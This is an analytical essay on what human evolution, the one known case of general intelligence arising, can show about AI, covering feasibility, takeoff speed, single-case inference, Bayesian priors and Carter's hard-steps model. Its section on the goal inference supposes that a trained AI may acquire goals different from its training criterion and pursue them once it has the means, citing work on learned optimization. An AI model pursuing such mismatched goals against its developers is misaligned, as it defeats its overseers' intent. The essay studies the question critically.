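# Human evolution as the single known case of general intelligence emerging: what it can and cannot show about AI

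## What is the single case, and what is inferred from it about AI?

Human evolution is the only well-documented case in which an unintelligent process produced general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and solve problems across many unfamiliar domains, including ones that played no part in producing that ability. Humans now do organic chemistry and land probes on Mars, though none of our ancestors survived by doing either. Writers on artificial intelligence have relied on this case for decades, largely because they had no other. Some conclude from it that engineers can build general intelligence, some that it may arrive abruptly, and some that a machine trained towards one goal may come to pursue a different one. People disagree about whether the AI systems of 2026 are already a second case.

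### From apes to industry

The human line split from the line that led to chimpanzees and bonobos about six million years ago. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) used complete genomes of six ape species to date the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago; *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* (2024) puts it nearer 7 million. Brain size changed little over the next four million years or so. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives an average brain volume of 405 ml for chimpanzees and 446 ml for *Australopithecus afarensis*, an African species that lived between roughly 3.9 and 3.0 million years ago. The average then rose to 959 ml in Asian *Homo erectus* and 1,330 ml in people alive today. It is less clear how steady this growth was. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene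 evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) finds two phases of growth, one from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and one that began about 700,000 years ago, with little change in between. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) fitted models to 285 fossil individuals and found gradual growth within each species, faster in the later ones. Tattersall and colleagues see a more irregular pattern, in which brains enlarged separately in at least three branches of *Homo* and have since shrunk in our own species from an Ice Age average of 1,499 ml.

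Stone tools came before big brains. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the oldest known tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, to about 3.3 million years ago, the first hand-axes to about 1.75 million years ago, and the first certain use of fire to 780,000 years ago. Cumulative culture came later. Many animals learn traditions from one another, as *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission in the human lineage* (2025) points out. In cumulative culture, each generation also builds on the improvements of the last, until people routinely use know-how that nobody could invent alone in a lifetime. To date its beginning, Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make ancient tools. They compared the counts with a baseline for what is achievable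 without cumulative culture, which they estimated from the tools of other primates and from toolmaking experiments. The counts, as reported in ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million years*, range from two to four steps until 1.8 million years ago, reach seven over the following 1.2 million years, and reach eighteen by about 600,000 years ago. The tools clearly exceed the baseline only after that last date.

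Language is harder to date because speech leaves no fossils. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) infer a latest possible date for the capacity for language in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago*. Every living human population has full language, so the capacity must be older than the first division among those populations, which fifteen genetic studies together place at about 135,000 years ago. Ornaments, engraved pigments and similar signs of symbolic thought became routine about 100,000 years ago. The capacity for language could be far older, since Key thinks making hand-axes may already have required some form of it more than a million years ago. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and industry about 250 years ago, so they occupy the last 0.2 percent and 0.004 percent of a six-million-year span, and brains did not grow during either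 period.

### Selection, fitness and gradient descent

Natural selection produced all this up to the cultural part, and much of the cultural part too. It is an optimizer, a process that repeatedly keeps changes that score better on some measure, called the training criterion. In evolution the criterion is reproductive success, and the scoring is just some organisms leaving more descendants than others.

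The ability to digest milk in adulthood shows how natural selection works. Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after infancy. Where people took up herding, adults with a variant that kept them producing lactase could live partly on milk, and they left slightly more children. Such variants spread independently in several populations. A slight advantage is enough for a variant to spread. In the simplest model, with one copy of the gene per organism, a variant that yields 1 percent more surviving offspring multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1.01 each generation. It goes from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent in about 920 generations, or 23,000 years at 25 years per generation. This process involves no foresight. If a variant reduces the number of offspring its carriers have now, selection tends to remove it, even if further changes would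 have made it very useful.

Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in spreading its genes, through its own offspring and through those of relatives. It is a slightly better measure than a count of the organism's own children, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is their degree of relatedness, *b* is the number of offspring the relative gains, and *c* is the number the helper gives up. Full sisters have an *r* of one half. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more, *rb* is 1.5 and *c* is 1, so genes that dispose animals to this kind of sacrifice will spread. When people speak of what evolution selected humans "for", they usually mean inclusive fitness.

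Modern AI systems come from a different optimizer, gradient descent. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and gradient descent trains it by repeatedly adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose a network has a single parameter, *w*, which multiplies its input. The task is to turn an input of 2 into an output of 6, and the training criterion is the squared error, (2*w* − 6)². If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error at that point is 4 × (2 − 6) = −16, so raising *w* lowers the error. Gradient descent then raises *w* by 0.05 times the size of the slope, to 1.8, which makes the output 3.6 and the squared error 5.76. A second step takes *w* to 2.28 and the squared error to about 2.07. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, the right answer, though nobody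 entered that value. The same procedure trains large language models, which have billions of parameters or more.

Natural selection has to wait for useful variants to arise by chance, while gradient descent calculates which direction to adjust the network. People compare the two because both preserve whatever changes happen to score well on a criterion, but neither copies the criterion itself into the organism or the network.

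### Three inferences

The feasibility inference is the oldest of the three. Blind selection produced general intelligence, so engineers, who can plan ahead and borrow from nature's designs, ought to be able to produce it too, and in much less time. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, compares evolution to a drunkard's walk, slow and erratic, and points out that it still produced general intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec was an early advocate of the inference. His 1976 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* conceded that human performance in most areas looked as elusive as ever after thirty years of computers. Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover*, argued by analogy with evolution that research on roving robots was on the direct path to human equivalence, because almost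 all the natural systems with anything like intelligence are large animals that move around. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the feasibility inference more formally in 2010. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, credit it to "several authors" and mostly examine the objection that any observer will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was.

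The speed inference became prominent through a debate in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Over a long series of blog posts, they argued about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a prospect they nicknamed "foom". The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). One of Yudkowsky's posts, "Surprised by Brains", is an imaginary dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic who have watched the universe up to the arrival of humans and are arguing about what humans might do. The Skeptic wrongly expects nothing drastic, for reasons that sound sensible. Animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything drastic. Chimpanzees split from the human line only a few million years ago and, by the Skeptic's figure, share 95 percent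 of its genome, so the Skeptic concludes that they should be about 95 percent as good as humans at trading ideas.

Yudkowsky argues that a small amount of extra optimization, applied to a brain that was already most of the way there, made an enormous difference in what its owners could do. If small improvements to a mind can have such large effects, AI might also go from modest to very great capability in a short time, a change usually called takeoff. The Believer leaves open why this happened with humans and offers several possible explanations: learning that compounds during a long childhood, a critical threshold in cognition, or a feedback loop in a brain powerful enough to control itself. Hanson instead saw the same episode as a case of useful innovations that could not spread between species. He also placed it in a series in which humans displaced chimpanzees, farmers displaced hunters,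 and industry displaced farming. Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard to belong on the list.

The goal inference starts from a difference between what evolution selected for and what people want. Selection favored inclusive genetic fitness in our ancestors for millions of years, yet hardly anyone aims at it. People want food, sex, friendship, status and music, and many who understand evolution use contraception. This is a goal mismatch, in which the goals a system acquires differ from the training criterion that shaped it. By analogy, an AI trained to score well on some criterion might acquire a different goal, and might pursue it once it had the means. Some writers say "will" instead of "might", a stronger claim that needs much more support from the human case. Around 1990, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides were already describing organisms as executing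 adaptations that had worked in the past rather than pursuing fitness. Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in blog essays from 2007 onwards. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave it a technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which used human evolution as its running example of an optimizer that produces another optimizer with goals of its own.

These inferences should probably be judged separately, because each one uses a different fact about the event, but people often accept or reject them together as "the evolution analogy". If the human line had split from the chimpanzee line 200 million years ago and developed its present abilities at a slow, steady pace, the speed inference would have no evidence behind it. The feasibility inference would lose very little, since blind selection would still have produced general intelligence. If people wanted above all to spread their genes,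 and so were eager to donate to sperm banks and avoided contraception, the goal inference would fail and the other two would be unaffected. If general intelligence were a fluke that arises on one suitable planet in a trillion, the feasibility inference would be badly weakened, but this would have no bearing on what a mind comes to want once an optimizer has shaped it.

The inferences also differ in how closely AI development has to resemble evolution. The feasibility inference requires little resemblance, only that engineers can match, by any method, what selection achieved without a plan. The speed inference requires the relation between effort spent on a mind and ability gained to be similar in brains and machines, at least near the human level. The goal inference depends on the details of how an optimizer instils motives. Selection acts on genes, which build a brain that then learns for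 a lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters directly. Someone could therefore accept that humans ended up with goals of their own and still doubt that trained networks will.

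## How much can one instance show?

Anyone who argues from a single event has to decide how much to ask of it. Take the goal inference, and grant for the moment that humans really did acquire goals other than spreading their genes. At least four claims about optimizers might follow, and each asks more of the evidence than the one above it:

- An optimizer can produce a system whose goals differ from the training criterion.
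- Optimizers usually produce such systems.
- They do so because of a particular feature of the process, for example that selection scores behaviour and has no access to motives.
- The goals will differ by a particular amount, perhaps so much that a capable system would sacrifice most of its score on the criterion to get what it wants.

The other two inferences have the same weaker and stronger forms. One could claim that a blind process can produce general intelligence, that it usually will if it runs for long enough, that it does so because of language, or that it needs about six million years to do so starting from an ape.

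The human case alone shows only that something is possible, but one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. Humans are a counterexample to the claim that, because training rewards only satisfying a criterion, the trained system must end up wanting to satisfy it. But they show only that some optimizer can produce a different result, and whether gradient descent can do what natural selection did is a further question.

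A single case gives much less support to the claim that optimizers usually produce goal mismatches. If only 5 percent of optimizers produced one, the first optimizer examined would still show a mismatch one time in twenty. So by the usual 95 percent standard, one observed mismatch rules out only rates below 5 percent. Even this weak result assumes that evolution was a random draw, which is doubtful for the origin of intelligence because only planets that produced intelligence have observers.

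Causes are even harder to establish from one case. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its account of the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, describes the standard method of listing possible causes, comparing cases, and eliminating candidates until one remains. With one case there is nothing to compare. Bigger brains, better tools, fire and language all arrived in the same lineage, and any of them might have mattered. A single case can reveal a cause if someone can intervene on it. *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), by the philosopher of science John Norton, gives the example of a lamp that won't light. If a new bulb fixes it, the old bulb was very probably to blame, because changing the bulb is unlikely to cure any other defect. Nobody can rerun human evolution with one factor changed, but we can work out which changes would be informative.

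A claim about magnitude requires some idea of how much cases vary, which a single case can't provide. The usual estimate of variance divides by the number of cases minus one, which is zero here. Brains roughly tripled in size in the human lineage, but another lineage might have needed a tenfold increase, or none, to reach general intelligence.

### Bismuth, wax and crows

Still, scientists sometimes learn everything they want from a sample of one. Norton compares two inferences with exactly the same form: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all of them do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all of them do. Chemists rely on the bismuth inference so routinely that textbooks print melting points measured on a few samples, while the wax inference is fragile. The bismuth inference even supports a claim about size, because it gives a specific melting point.

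In *A System of Logic* (Book III, chapter 3), Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to support a generalization, when thousands of agreeing instances sometimes count for very little. He thought that whoever could answer "knows more of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients". When a competent chemist reports the properties of a new substance, for example, people accept that every sample will share them, though the chemist may have examined only one. But one reliable witness who had caught a grey crow would outweigh every sighting of a black one.

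Mill's own remarks suggest an answer. People learn from experience how far to trust experience in a given area. Animals vary much more in colour than in body layout, so a report of black swans was more credible than a report of men with heads below their shoulders, even when Europeans had seen neither.

Norton turns this into a general theory. No rule of the form "some A's are B's, therefore all A's are B's" is reliable everywhere, and attempts to patch the rule tend to be circular. If the rule is restricted to "uniform" classes, for instance, it is hard to say what "uniform" means except "a class for which the rule works" without mentioning particular facts about bismuth and wax. The bismuth inference rests on a fact about chemistry, that samples of an element generally agree in their physical properties. No such fact covers wax, because "wax" is a generic name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.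 Before the chemistry of Lavoisier and his successors, nobody was in a good position to tell which substances were like bismuth. Even the fact about elements can have exceptions, since sulphur comes in several forms with different melting points.

The term "optimizer" picks out processes by what they do, so it covers natural selection, gradient descent and even a cook who adjusts a recipe by taste. These processes work on different materials by different means, which is a reason to expect optimizers to vary about as much as waxes do, and more than samples of bismuth.

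A defender of the inference can reply that the feature all optimizers share, selection by score, may be what matters. Two motives that produce the same behaviour during optimization earn the same score, so selection by score does not favour the one that matches the criterion. On this view, the human case can support a conclusion about optimizers roughly as melting one sample can support a conclusion about all bismuth. The property follows from something all members of the class share, so one case is enough to check the reasoning. This seems to be the best way to defend a broad conclusion from a single case, but it depends on the claim about motives and scores, which needs its own evidence. That claim leaves out, for example, whether a given optimizer can build some motives more easily than others.

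Norton regards this kind of shift as progress. It moves the risk of error from a general rule of inference, where people can do little to assess it, to a factual claim about a particular domain, which they can investigate.

### What makes an analogy good

The argument from evolution to AI is also an argument by analogy, which infers that two systems share a further feature because they are known to be similar in other ways. Textbooks usually advise counting similarities and differences, but this works badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a counterexample that it attributes to Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. For example, if A stands in either relation to B, and B to C, then A stands in it to C. Swans of the same colour often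 gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets, which also started from one instance, is a closer parallel to the human case. The planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, take their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons, so Reid thought it "not unreasonable" that they too might have inhabitants. Later philosophers disagreed about how good the argument was. Mill gave it little weight because people knew so little about the properties that might be relevant. In 1933, Susan Stebbing found it suggestive, since Reid had concluded only that life there was reasonable to suppose.

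In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for a good scientific analogy. The two systems must share observable features. In the better-understood system, those features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred in the other. And the two systems must not be known to differ in any property essential to that connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these conditions as a real advance but too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path, and inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning as it attracted the fluid. This was a good argument even though Franklin knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction.

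In 2010, Paul Bartha replaced Hesse's conditions with two looser ones. The first, which he calls prior association, requires a clear connection in the source system between the known similarities and the further feature. This connection can be a cause, a statistical correlation or a mathematical proof. The second, which he calls potential for generalization, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target system, with no critical difference to prevent it.

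Bartha's test shows what the dispute over the goal inference depends on. The source is human evolution and the target is AI training. One proposed connection is the argument about scores and motives. If that argument explains why humans came to want things other than fitness, gradient descent has the relevant feature too, and it matters little that it adjusts a network directly. Another proposed connection is that selection could shape motives only indirectly, through genes. On that account, the directness of gradient descent is a critical difference, and the analogy fails. So two people can agree on every similarity and difference between evolution and AI training and still disagree about the analogy, because they disagree about what caused the human outcome. One case on its own can't settle that causal question.

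The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that calling a conclusion plausible can mean either that it has a certain probability or only that it deserves further investigation. Franklin's list ended with "Let the experiment be made." Many analogies in science have had this second, more modest purpose, and the human case serves it well. It gave researchers a reason to look for goal mismatches in trained systems before they had any other. Problems arise when someone confidently predicts an experiment's result from an analogy that was only good enough to motivate the experiment.

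The same entry raises an objection to Norton that applies with some force to AI. An inference is easy to evaluate when it rests on a known uniformity. Galileo could infer mountains on the moon from points of light ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. Norton's theory offers less guidance when the uniformity is itself in doubt or is the thing people are trying to infer. The two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether natural selection and gradient descent obey a common law about goals. The theory can help them identify what kind of fact to look for, but they still have to find it.

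### Putting numbers on one case

How much one case shows depends on background knowledge. Let *p* be the chance that an optimizer of a certain class yields a goal mismatch. Someone with no idea what *p* is might start from a uniform prior, which means that before seeing any evidence they treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. They would then predict a mismatch with probability 1/2. Observing one mismatch weights each value of *p* in proportion to *p*, which raises the average to (1/3) ÷ (1/2), or 2/3. That average is their new probability that the next optimizer in the class will yield a mismatch.

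Choosing the uniform prior means taking a view about the class, even though the prior looks neutral. It treats a mixture, in which some optimizers yield mismatches and others don't, as being as likely as anything else. Somebody else might think that almost all members of the class yield mismatches or almost none do, without knowing which. The prior Beta(0.1, 0.1) represents this opinion. It puts about three-quarters of its weight on values of *p* below 0.05 or above 0.95, where the uniform prior puts a tenth. Under this prior, the probability of a mismatch also starts at 1/2, but one observed mismatch raises it to 1.1/1.2, or about 0.92.

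Both priors belong to the family Beta(*a*, *a*), in which one mismatch moves the prediction from 1/2 to (*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1). The uniform prior has *a* = 1. With *a* = 10, which puts most of its weight on fairly even mixtures, the same mismatch moves the prediction to only 0.52.

The 2/3 comes from Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability of success on the next trial, after *s* successes in *n* trials, is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), many scholars thought the rule often violated common sense. For example, after one sample of bismuth has melted at 271°C, the rule gives the next sample only a two-in-three chance of doing the same, and the next hundred samples about a 2 percent chance of all doing so. The remedy was to give the universal generalization its own prior probability, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane was apparently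 the first to propose a specific rule that did this, in 1932. If "always" and "never" each get a quarter of the prior, and the remaining half is spread evenly over the values between, one success raises the probability of "always" to 1/2 and the probability of success in the next case to 5/6. A chemist, who knows how elements behave, would start with much more than a quarter on each extreme.

Where could such knowledge about optimizers come from? *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) models how people acquire this kind of knowledge. It starts with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman about bags of marbles. A single black marble from a new bag is weak evidence about the rest of that bag. But if every earlier bag was all black or all white, one black marble is good evidence that the new bag is all black. The model estimates from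 earlier bags how much the marbles within a bag tend to vary. After training on twenty bags of twenty marbles, each bag a single colour, the model learned almost as much from one marble from a new bag as from twenty. When the earlier bags were mixed, it needed many draws to infer that most of a new bag was black.

In these terms, evolution is one marble from one bag, and we haven't seen what is in the other bags. A person who applies the Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior to optimizers is assuming what the model had to learn from twenty bags. They may be right, if the argument about scores and motives is sound, but they didn't learn it from the human case.

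All these figures concern optimizers in the same class as evolution. Applying them to AI also requires *r*, the probability that AI training belongs to that class. Suppose that if it doesn't, evolution is irrelevant and the prediction for AI stays at 1/2. With *r* = 0.2, the uniform prior gives 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/2, or about 0.53, and the Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior gives about 0.58.

| Prior for the class | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.2 |
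|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly uniform in kind, Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Any rate equally likely, Beta(1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Fairly even mixture, Beta(10, 10) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Every entry uses the same observation and would be 0.50 without it. The entries differ only because of how uniform the class is and how relevant it is to AI, both matters of background knowledge. Observing the human mismatch doesn't change *r*, because the mismatch had probability 1/2 under these numbers whether or not AI training belongs in the same class.

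The 1/2 for an unrelated AI is also only a placeholder. With *r* = 0.2 and the Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, someone whose knowledge of machine learning led them to use 0.1 instead would go from 0.18 before considering humans to about 0.26 after. That is a noticeable change, but not nearly enough to justify saying that AI "will" have the wrong goals.

One case can be strong evidence. If the only two hypotheses are that 95 percent of optimizers yield mismatches and that 5 percent do, one mismatch favours the first by 19 to 1. People who began with even odds should now be 95 percent confident in the first hypothesis, and people who began at 100 to 1 against it should be about 16 percent confident. A mismatch is much weaker evidence when the hypotheses are less extreme, and favours a rate of 90 percent over a rate of 50 percent by only 1.8 to 1.

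Astrobiologists have had a similar argument about life, which is also a sample of one. Life appeared on Earth fairly soon after the planet became habitable, which seems to suggest that life starts easily. Lineweaver and Davis concluded in 2002, with 95 percent confidence, that life arises on more than 13 percent of Earth-like planets. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) objected that their uniform prior is "actually quite informative", because it puts most of its weight on moderate probabilities and neglects extreme ones. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) found that the answer depends mainly on the choice of prior, and that the early start is consistent with an arbitrarily low chance of life arising. A single case of life with a separate origin would be much stronger evidence than the early start.

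A later paper, *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), used a prior meant to be as objective as possible. It found that the evidence favours, by a factor of more than 3, the hypothesis that life is common, provided that other worlds have conditions sufficiently like those of the early Earth and keep them for a billion years or more. A factor of 3 raises a prior probability of 50 percent to 75 percent, and one of 0.1 percent to about 0.3 percent. The proviso has the same role here as *r* has for AI, since the analysis itself concerns only the Earth.

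### When many cases count as few

An obvious response is to collect more cases. Billions of people have goals, and so do many other animals, which evolution also produced. But these cases are related to one another, and related cases partly repeat the same information. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the related ones. For *n* cases with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, it is

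*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0, the cases are independent and all *n* count, while if ρ is 1, every case repeats the first and together they count as one. With 100 cases and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 100/50.5, or about two. A million cases at the same correlation still count as just under two, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ.

Medical researchers run into this problem when they recruit patients through doctors. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) works through a trial in which four doctors each recruited 32 patients. Patients of the same doctor tend to resemble one another, and with a correlation of only 0.017, the 128 patients gave as much information as 84 independent ones. The trial's chance of detecting the effect it was looking for fell from 80 percent to 61 percent. Adding new groups makes up for this loss with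 fewer patients than enlarging the existing groups. To get back to 80 percent with four doctors, the trial would have needed almost 80 patients from each, about 320 in all, while with sixteen doctors it would have needed ten from each, or 160 in all.

The number of cases depends on the question. A survey of a million people is excellent evidence about what humans want. But those people count as little more than one case of what optimizers in general produce, because they share one evolutionary history and most of their genes. Chimpanzees, dogs and crows add some evidence, but they inherited much of their nervous systems from ancestors they share with us, and the same optimizer, evolution, shaped them too.

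The priors above also imply values for the correlation in this formula. With a Beta(*a*, *a*) prior, the correlation between members of the same class is 1/(2*a* + 1), which is 1/3 for the uniform prior and about 0.83 for Beta(0.1, 0.1). One observed mismatch raises the predicted probability of a mismatch in the next member by half that correlation. A prior that makes a single case very informative about its own class therefore makes further cases from that class nearly redundant as evidence about other classes. On the Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, a hundred products of natural selection would count as 1.2 independent cases. Someone who thinks humans alone are strong evidence about evolved minds shouldn't also cite a hundred other species as independent evidence about optimizers in general.

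Nobody knows the right value of ρ for the goals of evolved or trained systems, and it can't be estimated from evolution alone. Killip and colleagues define the correlation as the variance between groups divided by the total variance, so estimating it takes at least two groups. To learn how far natural selection resembles other optimizers, researchers have to study some of the others. They should expect the same problem there, since a thousand training runs of similar networks on similar text may also count as only a few independent ones.

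## Does the evolution of humans show that general intelligence is easy to produce?

Chalmers's version of the feasibility inference has two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Moravec had earlier made a similar case by comparison with flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane. The comparison is a little too favourable to AI, because flight evolved separately in each of those groups and so was clearly not a fluke, whereas human-like intelligence has evolved only once, as far as anyone knows.

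Shulman and Bostrom split Chalmers's second premise into two claims: that human intelligence wasn't extremely hard for evolution to produce, and that whatever isn't extremely hard for evolution isn't extremely hard for engineers either. People can defend the second claim by arguing that engineers will find their own method or that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun evolution. Anyone who relies on engineers' ingenuity needs a separate reason to trust it, and someone who trusts it enough doesn't need evolution at all, because they would expect engineers to succeed even at something that was extremely hard for evolution. With either defense, the evolutionary argument still needs the first claim, and the existence of humans supports that claim much less than it seems to.

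### What observers are bound to find

Human-level intelligence might develop on most planets that have life, or it might take such extraordinary luck that only one living planet in 10^1000 ever produces it. Either way, everyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. If we were certain to find intelligence in our own past under either hypothesis, finding it there gives us no reason to prefer one to the other.

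Whether "certain to find" is the right description depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and philosophers disagree about that. Shulman and Bostrom work through the two leading proposals:

- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA):** reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers of some kind, such as all humans or all evolved intelligent beings.
- **The self-indication assumption (SIA):** given that you exist, favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do, other things being equal. In practice people add it to SSA.

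In their example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of these people and don't know your number. Under SSA, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then learn that your room is one of the first ten, the probability of heads rises to 100/101, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1 percent of people would be after tails. With SIA added, you start by thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that your room is one of the first ten then brings you back to even odds.

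The same reasoning applies if the rooms are planets. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the observers, our existence favours neither hypothesis, so the objection to the feasibility inference stands. Under SIA, the objection fails because the easy hypothesis predicts 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, and our existence multiplies its odds against the hard hypothesis by that factor. Even if all the other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still be almost certain that the hard hypothesis is false.

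The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses on which intelligence takes billions of years to evolve but arrives fairly often, over those on which it evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few civilizations would find, as we do, that it took over four billion years on their planet, and aliens might have settled the Earth before we appeared.

SIA also requires anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) adds that SIA would make it hard to refute a theory on which every planet has an absurd number of copies of itself on "other planes". Some philosophers accept these consequences. But a forecast about AI that depends on SIA is only as secure as SIA, and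 it would have been nearly the same whatever biologists had found.

SSA has its own weakness, because someone has to choose which kind of observer to count. In the coin example, if you count only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the room number is no evidence about the coin. But SSA does let the details of evolution matter. Echolocation, for example, isn't necessary for intelligence, so observers needn't find it on their planet. Suppose we thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 percent or 100 percent of planets with observers. Seeing bats should then make us think the higher figure is 100 times as likely as the lower one. People who reject SIA can therefore still treat when and how often traits evolved as possible evidence.

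### Carter's hard steps

The argument from timing goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, who pointed out in 1983 that humans took as long to evolve as the sun lasts, to within a factor of about two. He thought this odd, because biology sets one time and the physics of stars sets the other. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than stars age, we would probably have found ourselves on a younger Earth. If it typically took about as long, that would be a coincidence. But if it typically takes far longer than a star lasts, it won't evolve in time on almost any planet, and on the few where it does, it will most likely appear late in the star's life. Carter concluded that intelligent life is rare.

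He modelled the delay as a series of hard steps, meaning necessary steps whose average waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. Suppose there are *k* of them, that they must happen in order, and that the planet is habitable for a time *T*. Once step *i* becomes possible, it has the same small chance of happening in any year, with an average wait of *aᵢ*. The probability density for a wait of length *t* is then

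(1/*aᵢ*) e^(−*t*/*aᵢ*).

Because *aᵢ* is much longer than *T*, the exponential is close to 1 and the density is close to 1/*aᵢ* for any wait that fits into *T*. A step that takes a trillion years on average is about as likely to happen after one billion years as after three billion. Multiplying the densities for all *k* steps gives 1/(*a*₁*a*₂…*aₖ*), which is the same for every set of waits that adds up to less than *T*. So on the planets that succeed, every such set of waits is equally likely, however hard the individual steps were.

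The time left over after the last step makes one more interval, and the *k* + 1 intervals always add up to *T*. Since all the combinations are equally likely, swapping any two intervals gives a combination that is just as likely. The intervals therefore all have the same average length, *T*/(*k* + 1).

With *k* = 4 steps and *T* = 5 billion years available, planets that complete every step do so on average at 1, 2, 3 and 4 billion years, with 1 billion left over. The difficulty of the steps affects only the chance that a planet succeeds, which is about *T*^*k*/(*k*! *a*₁*a*₂…*aₖ*), where *aᵢ* is the average time step *i* takes. If each step takes 100 billion years on average, roughly one planet in 4 million completes all four. If each takes a trillion, roughly one in 38 billion does. People on the successful planets would find the same average schedule in both cases.

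In an example from Robin Hanson, which Shulman and Bostrom quote, someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. You hear only about the attempts in which all five locks are opened within the hour. In those attempts, the two easy locks take about as long as you would expect, but the three hard ones all take similar times, around a quarter of an hour. A lock that took a million years on average would also take about a quarter of an hour in the successful attempts.

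These are averages, and any one planet can differ greatly from them. In the four-step example, the standard deviation of each interval is about 0.8 billion years. Still, the Earth fits the pattern reasonably well. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei (eukaryotes), animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest are only two or three times the shortest.

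The estimated number of steps has changed much more. Carter first allowed one or two, because he thought the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the sun burned steadily, a total of about 10 billion years. Later climate models predicted that complex life would last only about another billion years, and in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) he raised the number to five or six. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) estimates that the biosphere could last up to another 1.86 billion years, and associates that lifespan with two hard steps.

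### What the timing can rule out

Shulman and Bostrom use the model to limit how much luck could have contributed to our evolution. The chance of finishing *k* hard steps within a time *T* is proportional to *T*^*k*, so the chance that a successful planet has at least *x* years left over is (1 − *x*/*T*)^*k*. If *T* is 5.5 billion years and the Earth has 1.1 billion left, then with seven hard steps, 21 percent of successful planets would have finished as early as the Earth did. With twenty steps, about 1 percent would have, and with a hundred, about two in ten billion. Luck therefore can't have sped up our evolution at hundreds of separate points.

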